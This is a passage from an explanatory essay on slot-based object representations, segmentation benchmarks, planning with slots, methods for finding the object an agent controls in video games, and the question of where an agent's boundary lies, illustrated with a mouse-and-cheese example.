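| SlotDiffusion (slots) | 66.9 | 43.6 | 67.6 | 26.4 |
| DINOSAUR (slots) | 67.0 | 34.5 | 71.1 | 24.2 |
| Fine-tuned DINOSAUR (slots) | 73.3 | 44.2 | 71.1 | 29.9 |
| HQES (segmentation) | 79.3 | 65.4 | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| SAM (segmentation) | 79.7 | 73.5 | 84.7 | 69.7 |

The segmentation models scored best on every measure, even though neither had trained on these scenes, while the fine-tuned slot method had. HQES trained on only about 151,000 images, so the result does not depend on a training set as large as SAM's 11 million images. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that separating objects is largely solved and that researchers should study what the separation is useful for.

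A classifier may recognise a water bird by the water behind it and fail when the bird is on land. To avoid this, Rubinstein and colleagues also tried cutting out each object, placing it on a grey background and classifying it alone. In a test with birds, accuracy on the worst group of images rose from 83.6% to 92.1% with masks from the slot method and to 96.0% with masks from HQES. However, they used the correct answer to help choose which object to classify. When they relied only on how confident several classifiers were, accuracy with HQES was 86.8%. On another set of images, the same procedure lowered accuracy from 91.9% without masks to 88.6%. Good masks are therefore not enough without a reliable way to pick the relevant one.

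Rubinstein and colleagues themselves give the best defence of the older tests. Nobody knows the true variables behind a real photograph, so researchers check indirectly whether each slot redraws a single object. Another defence is that infants learn about objects without anyone drawing masks for them, so a theory of how they do it should not use masks either. Rubinstein and colleagues answer that infants can rely on motion, depth and other senses. That is a reason to use richer data, but not human-made masks. Relying on masks also leaves the boundary question unanswered, because a model trained on them reproduces the boundaries that people drew without explaining why those were the right ones.

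One can also reply that slots are for more than outlining objects. A robot has to predict how objects will move, and a slot gives it a short list of numbers to predict from. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026), Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues tested this benefit, though not as an answer to Rubinstein and colleagues. They trained networks to predict how slots change after each action and used the predictions to plan. In PushT, their main task, the planner has to move a T-shaped block to a goal. To vary the quality of the slots, they used the slot network from different stages of its training and left the rest of the system unchanged.

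Better separation went with better planning. Success had correlations of 0.96 and 0.94 with the two measures in the table above, computed over video. The gains levelled off once the slots were good, and on a second task with cubes they levelled off early. The planner succeeded in 84.7% of attempts with good slots and 74.7% with an older slot network that broke objects into fragments. The older network caught up, at 85.3%, only when it also received the robot's position and an additional training exercise. The correlations don't establish that separation caused the better planning, because a network that has trained for longer may also improve in other ways.

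The comparison with planners that use no slots is less favourable. When Nazirjonov and colleagues changed the appearance of the objects, the slot planner's performance dropped the least, but a planner that used similar pretrained features without slots was almost as robust. One that learned everything from scratch did much worse. All the planners failed when the objects changed shape. The pretrained features seem to account for most of the robustness, so the evidence does not yet show that dividing a scene into slots makes a planner robust. Slots still appear useful in some systems. *SlotDiT* (2026) reports that a slot-based generator of robot video solved block-moving tasks that generators without slots struggled with, and that individual slots corresponded to parts of the scene.

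### Finding the object under control

In PushT, the pusher, the block and the goal each get their own slot, but nothing in the slots indicates that the pusher is the agent. Similarly, a film of a clockwork toy that always goes right would produce the same kind of slots as a film of a living mouse.

A learner that acts has more information than a spectator, because it knows what it did. *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2018) uses that knowledge to find the part of a video game that the player controls. In *Freeway*, for example, many cars move across the screen, but only the chicken responds to the player's commands.

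Their network takes two successive frames and predicts which action the player took between them. It divides the screen into a 9 × 9 grid and makes a separate prediction for each cell, based on what the cell contains and how that has changed. It also gives each cell a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and the final prediction is the weighted combination. The cars move in the same way whatever the player does, so the cells that contain them don't help predict the action. To predict well, the network has to put its weight on the chicken, even though it is never given the chicken's position.

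Choi and colleagues checked the estimated location against the game's memory and found it was typically one or two cells off. They then rewarded the player for taking the controlled object to places it had rarely visited. The reward was 1/√n on the nth visit, with a separate count for each room and each number of points scored so far. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are very rare, a standard learning algorithm averaged 13 points without this bonus and 6,635 with it. Using the true location from the game's memory did no better, at 6,600. With a different algorithm and five times as much practice, the bonus raised the score from 29 to 11,618. The estimates were not good enough in *Private Eye*, however, where the player scored 5,316 with them and 24,296 with the true location.

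The method fails when actions have no effect, such as when the character is in the middle of a jump. It can also fail when the player nearly always takes the same action. Suppose a program steers the mouse while watching the film, choosing left and right equally often. It can guess its last choice with 75% accuracy from the mouse's position, but with only 50% accuracy from which side the cheese is on, so it will learn to look at the mouse. If it always steers right, it can guess the choice perfectly without looking at anything, so it gets no evidence of which object it controls, just as an outside observer got no evidence of a choice.

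Later work applies the same idea to whole objects. *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (2025) divides a video into slots and tests how well a linear formula predicts the recorded actions from each slot alone. With up to eight slots, one slot predicted the actions much better than the others, but with more slots the useful information was in a closely connected pair. A program trained to imitate the recorded behaviour from a single slot had any success only with the top-ranked slots.

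*Learning to Play Video Games with Intuitive Physics Priors* (2024) uses a shortcut, based on research with infants, to find the object the player controls. The method looks for an object with a unique appearance, then for one that is always on the screen, and tries the keys only if more than one candidate remains. This suits games designed around a single character. It does not help on the ice, where the mouse and the cheese are both unique and always present, so the method still has to try the keys to tell them apart.

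All these methods use a weaker notion of control than Cartesian frames do. In a frame, the mouse on the ice does not control its position, but its position still carries information about the action, which is enough for these methods. The weaker notion is practical, but it also covers anything that moves along with the mouse, such as its shadow or reflection, which predict the action equally well. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2026) turns this difficulty into a test for AI agents that work with images and language. The agent is in a room with a mirror and cannot see the colour of its own body directly. In one version, it has to find out which reflection follows its own actions, without mistaking another agent for itself, and then go to the cube of the same colour. Another version gives it false information in words to see whether it trusts the mirror.

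The learner in these experiments starts with a list of its own actions, as Hutter's agent does, and looks for their effects. It can discover that the chicken is its body in the game, but it does not discover that it is an agent or where the commands come from.

### The mouse on film

An outside observer with a film of the mouse does not have a list of its actions. Suppose each run's film shows the mouse in the middle and then on one side, with the cheese in view. A good slot model or segmentation model will outline the mouse and the cheese and record their positions. It cannot record which side the mouse chose, because a mouse that chose right and gripped looks exactly like one that chose left and slipped.

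More film does not help determine how often the mouse chooses right or how often it slips. A mouse that chooses right with probability 0.6 and slips with probability 0.25 ends up on the right in 55% of runs. So does one that chooses right with probability 0.75 and slips with probability 0.4, and one that chooses right with probability 0.55 and never slips. If the mouse cannot smell the cheese, all three produce the same films with the same frequencies. Brady and colleagues' theorem does not apply to the choice and the slip, because the image does not determine them.

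A better camera might reveal the mouse's choice by showing it turn its head before it sets off, but the choice would not get its own slot. The head and body move together, so by the irreducibility condition they belong to one object, and one slot would hold both the head's direction and the body's position. Kenton and colleagues draw the boundary between the choice and the position, so their boundary would divide the contents of that slot. The slot instead matches the boundary drawn by the biologist who counts the body as part of the mouse.

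Slots could still supply the variables that someone must otherwise choose by hand in Kenton and colleagues' method. An experimenter could use the slots for the mouse and the cheese to determine where the mouse ends up and whether it reaches the cheese. With only these two variables, the adaptation test labels the mouse's position as the decision, so the agent's boundary would be the slot model's outline of the mouse.
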